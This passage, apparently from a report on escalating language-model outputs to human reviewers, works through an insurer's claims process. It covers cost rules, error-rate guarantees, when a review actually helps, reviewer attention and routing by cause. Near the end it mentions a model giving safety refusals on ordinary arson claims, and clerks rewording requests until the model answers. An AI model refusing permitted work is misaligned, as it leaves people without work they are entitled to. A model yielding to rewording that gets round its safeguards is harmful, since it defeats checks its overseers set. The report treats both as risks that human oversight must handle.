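The paper's dollar figures overstate the saving. The formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, by leaving out the cost of the error and then subtracting it as well. For GPT-4o mini, the reported cost falls from $127 with no review to $38. Counting each error once gives roughly $120 for the combined predictor and more than $200 for the best single signal. A review in this study cost about 64% as much as an error, so escalation saved money only if more than 64% of the escalated judgements were wrong, and about two-thirds were. The insurer's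 reviews cost 25% as much as an error, so a predictor of the same quality would save the insurer far more.

On short videos in 12 languages, the predictor helped GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, but for three open-weight models it was no cheaper than the best single signal. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

Bachar and colleagues also removed one kind of input at a time. Removing the code probabilities usually worsened results the most. Removing stated confidence raised costs by 5–15%, and removing the abstention codes clearly raised them for two Gemini models, although abstentions made up less than 5% of the data. An insurer could build a similar predictor from hedge strength, stated reasons, agreement across samples and the software checks for missing pages, if it has enough marked claims to train on.

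Better ranking can save reviewers much time. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), clinicians checked and corrected a model's readings of patients' treatment histories until at most 5% of all patients, including those not checked, still had a wrong reading. They had to review 82% of patients in random order, 62% when they started with the model's lowest stated confidence, and 45% with the paper's selection method. Accuracy alone doesn't predict this workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points but which needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability.

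### Limiting the error rate among accepted answers

Some organisations need to guarantee a maximum error rate more than they need the lowest cost. For example, they may require that at most 10% of the answers they act on are wrong. If the insurer picks the threshold at which exactly 10% of its marked answers were wrong, the true error rate will be above 10% about half the time, so it needs a stricter threshold to allow for chance.

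Geifman and El-Yaniv built such a margin for image classifiers. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the same idea to language models with a method called CIC. It takes any score that tends to be higher for wrong answers. If a candidate threshold accepts n marked answers and k of them are wrong, the simplest upper limit on the true error rate is

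k/n + √(log(1/γ) / (2n))

where γ is the tolerated chance that the limit is too low. CIC picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the limit within the target.

Suppose a threshold accepts 500 marked answers and 30 are wrong, an observed error rate of 6%. With γ at 5%, the formula adds 5.5 points, giving 11.5%, so the threshold fails a 10% target. The Clopper–Pearson limit, which is exact for counts of this kind, is 8.1%, so the threshold passes. If the insurer compares 20 thresholds, it must split the 5% among them, because each one is another chance for a threshold to pass by luck. The exact limit then rises to about 9.6%, which is still within the target.

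Dong and Shinnou tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, scoring each answer by the disagreement among ten samples. On TriviaQA, with a 10% target and the exact limit, the systems answered between 52% and nearly 100% of questions. A 5% target was much harder to meet. For one model, CIC found no acceptable threshold in 99 of 100 random splits of the data. With the simpler formula, it found none in any split for six of the seven models. An insurer that gets this result can't base the promise on its signal.

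Some wrong answers look completely certain. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many TriviaQA questions on which all of a Qwen model's samples agreed, sometimes on a wrong answer. No threshold on agreement can separate those wrong answers from the right ones. Adding a classifier that predicted correctness from the model's internal activity generally helped, though not reliably on the hardest medical questions. They tested four small models, so the size of the problem may differ in larger ones. Hedging has the same weakness as a signal. In the insurer's example, 8% of answers without hedges are wrong, and no rule based on hedging alone can find them.

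Labelling more cases makes the margin smaller. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), where an uncertain judge model escalates to a stronger model, raising the number of labelled cases from 96 to 384 cut the median escalation rate from 32% to 13% and also lowered the error rate. The other way to accept more answers is to use a weaker guarantee. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) gives a method whose guarantee holds only as the number of labelled cases grows very large. With a 15% error target, the method accepted 6 to 7 percentage points more answers than the simple formula, and its error rates averaged about 14%.

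Two related methods use the exact limit. *COIN* (2025) applies it to uncertainty scores, and *I-CALM* (2026) to the confidence that a model states.

CIC's guarantee, like the one for image classifiers, holds only if future cases come from the same mix as the marked ones. The model and its settings must also stay fixed, the insurer must choose the candidate thresholds before seeing the results, and the marks must be correct. If one of these conditions fails, for instance because the supplier updates the model, the method does not detect the failure.

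Even when all this holds, the limit applies only to the average error rate across accepted answers. If 90% of accepted answers are household claims with a 4% error rate and 10% are cargo claims with a 40% error rate, the average is 7.6%, so the system meets a 10% target despite its errors on cargo claims. The insurer would catch this by calculating the cost rule separately for each group, which would show whether each kind of answer is worth reviewing.

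### Whether a review would help

As in learning to defer, a high chance of error is a reason to escalate a case only if the reviewer can do better. Suppose two files each have a 40% chance of a wrong answer. The first depends on a manufacturer's damage code that an adjuster knows, so review would cut the chance of error to 5%. In the second, the plumber has died and the pipe has been scrapped, so review would cut it only to 35%. If an error costs 20 and a review costs 5, the first review saves 7 in expected error costs and the second saves 1, so only the first is worth doing.

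In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. Their main test used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They replayed an agent's run up to a chosen point and then tried each option from there: let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. This let them compare what each choice would have achieved, which isn't possible with ordinary records.

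At points where a predictor put the risk of failure above 0.7, handing over was the best choice 46% of the time and quitting 48% of the time, so the risk score was no help in choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues then kept the inputs and the type of predictor the same and changed only the prediction target, from whether the agent would fail to how well a handover would turn out. The average shortfall from the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success scores about 1 and failure about -1.

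Rescaling one confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the shortfall unchanged. This kind of rescaling changes the scores but not the order of the cases, so a threshold can still only divide the cases in the same ways.

A live test on 300 new tasks compared two controllers that could hand tasks over to GPT-5.4. The controller trained on the results of handovers succeeded in 45% of tasks while handing over 35%. The one that relied on predicted failure succeeded in 37% while handing over 48%. Because the expert was a stronger model, these rates are weak evidence about human reviewers. Gains were also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only available help was having the same model check its own answer.

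An insurer can learn when an adjuster's help improves the result from the claims adjusters review, even though it can't process every claim both with and without one. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* that the best rule is to ask for help when the chance that it would improve the result is above a threshold. This rule uses help as rarely as possible while limiting missed support, the share of cases where help would have improved the result but the agent didn't ask for it. Because an agent can observe the benefit of help only when it asks, their algorithm also asks for help on a small random share of cases that seem not to need it.

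They compared it with letting the model decide when to ask for help, across four tasks and three models. At about the same level of missed support, one family of learned scores led to fewer requests for help in all 12 combinations of task and model. Using the model's own confidence as the score was unreliable and sometimes led to more requests than letting the model decide.

If the insurer randomly checked 2% of the 8,500 plain answers, it would pay 850 for 170 reviews. At an 8% error rate, perfect reviewers would prevent about 272 in losses, leaving a net cost of 578. For that modest amount, the insurer would learn which plain answers are wrong and whether adjusters can correct them.

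When reviewers can't look at everything the rule selects, the order matters too. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

chance of error × ease of correction × severity / cost of review

They tested this formula on 720 answers, half of them wrong, and reviewers could check 144. Almost all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether ranked by risk alone or by the formula. But after reviewers made corrections, 88% of the errors remained with the risk ranking and 72% with the formula, because the formula selected errors that reviewers could correct using the evidence.

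The corrections were simulated, using rules tied to the type of error. As a side effect, the ranking left every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence unreviewed, because those answers were hard to correct, and the errors that remained were more severe overall. An adjuster who can't find the right answer may still recognise a wrong one and stop the payment, which the insurer should count as a benefit of review.

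### Reviewers' attention

The worked example assumed that adjusters catch 80% of errors. People may do much worse when an answer looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%.

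Participants' confidence was little help in spotting the failures. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Python beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced Python programmers resolved 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

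Seeing an obvious failure may make people more attentive, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

If adjusters caught only 40% of the errors in hedged files, the insurer's total would be 28,300, more than the 25,600 it would cost to review nothing. Adjusters might do better than the programmers, since a hedge such as "although the plumber's report is undated" shows them where to look. The insurer can find out by putting some closed files with known errors in the queue and counting how many of the errors its adjusters catch.

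Reviewers may also take longer than planned. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants who were asked to oversee an AI grader began by marking all the tests themselves and comparing grades. If adjusters do the same, reviewing a claim takes as long as deciding it from scratch, and the confidence level below which claims are escalated should be lowered.

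A long queue can make each review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewer fatigue, without testing real reviewers, and concludes that escalating everything can be less safe than escalating less. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, matching them to cases they have the expertise to judge, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so it is hard to say how well such measures work in an office.

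### Routing by cause

A single queue wastes reviewers' time when the file needs something other than a review. Bachar and colleagues propose sending judgements with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using those with an inconclusive definition to improve the moderation policy. Using unclear definitions to improve the policy suits insurance well, but sending inconclusive evidence to a senior adjuster often doesn't help, because the missing information isn't in the file.

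| Sign in the reply or the logs | First step | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A page, file or fact is missing | Request it from the claimant and rerun the file | Adjuster decides on the available evidence |
| The model doesn't know a term or code | Specialist supplies the meaning | Specialist decides the claim |
| Safety refusal or filter flag | Policy reviewer checks whether the company permits the task | Adjuster decides the claim without the model |
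| The guidelines don't cover the case | Owner of the guidelines makes a ruling and amends them | Senior adjuster decides this claim only |
| The claim is of an unfamiliar kind | Adjuster for that kind of claim decides it | Stop automatic decisions on similar claims until people have checked a sample |
| Hedge with no stated reason | Apply the cost rule | – |

The stated reason for an abstention can be wrong, so the first step should cost little compared with a mistaken diagnosis. Suppose sending a file straight to an adjuster costs 5, while a letter to the claimant costs 1 and settles the file whenever a page really is missing. If q is the chance that a page is missing, writing first costs 1 + (1 − q) · 5 on average, which is less than 5 when q is above 20%. In the earlier example with matched files, a page was missing in 69% of abstentions on faulty equipment claims and 23% of those on suspected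 arson claims. Writing first would cut the average cost to 2.55 for equipment claims but only to 4.85 for arson claims, where it would hardly be worth the delay. Software that checks page numbers could usually determine whether a page is missing before anyone writes a letter.

Safety refusals need particular care, because a clerk under time pressure may reword the request until the model answers. The policy reviewer should decide whether the task is legitimate and record the decision. If the same refusal keeps happening on ordinary arson claims, the reviewer should raise it with the supplier.

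The insurer should record the outcome of each route. If claimants keep replying that the "missing" page was already in the file, the insurer should stop sending letters based only on the model's output.
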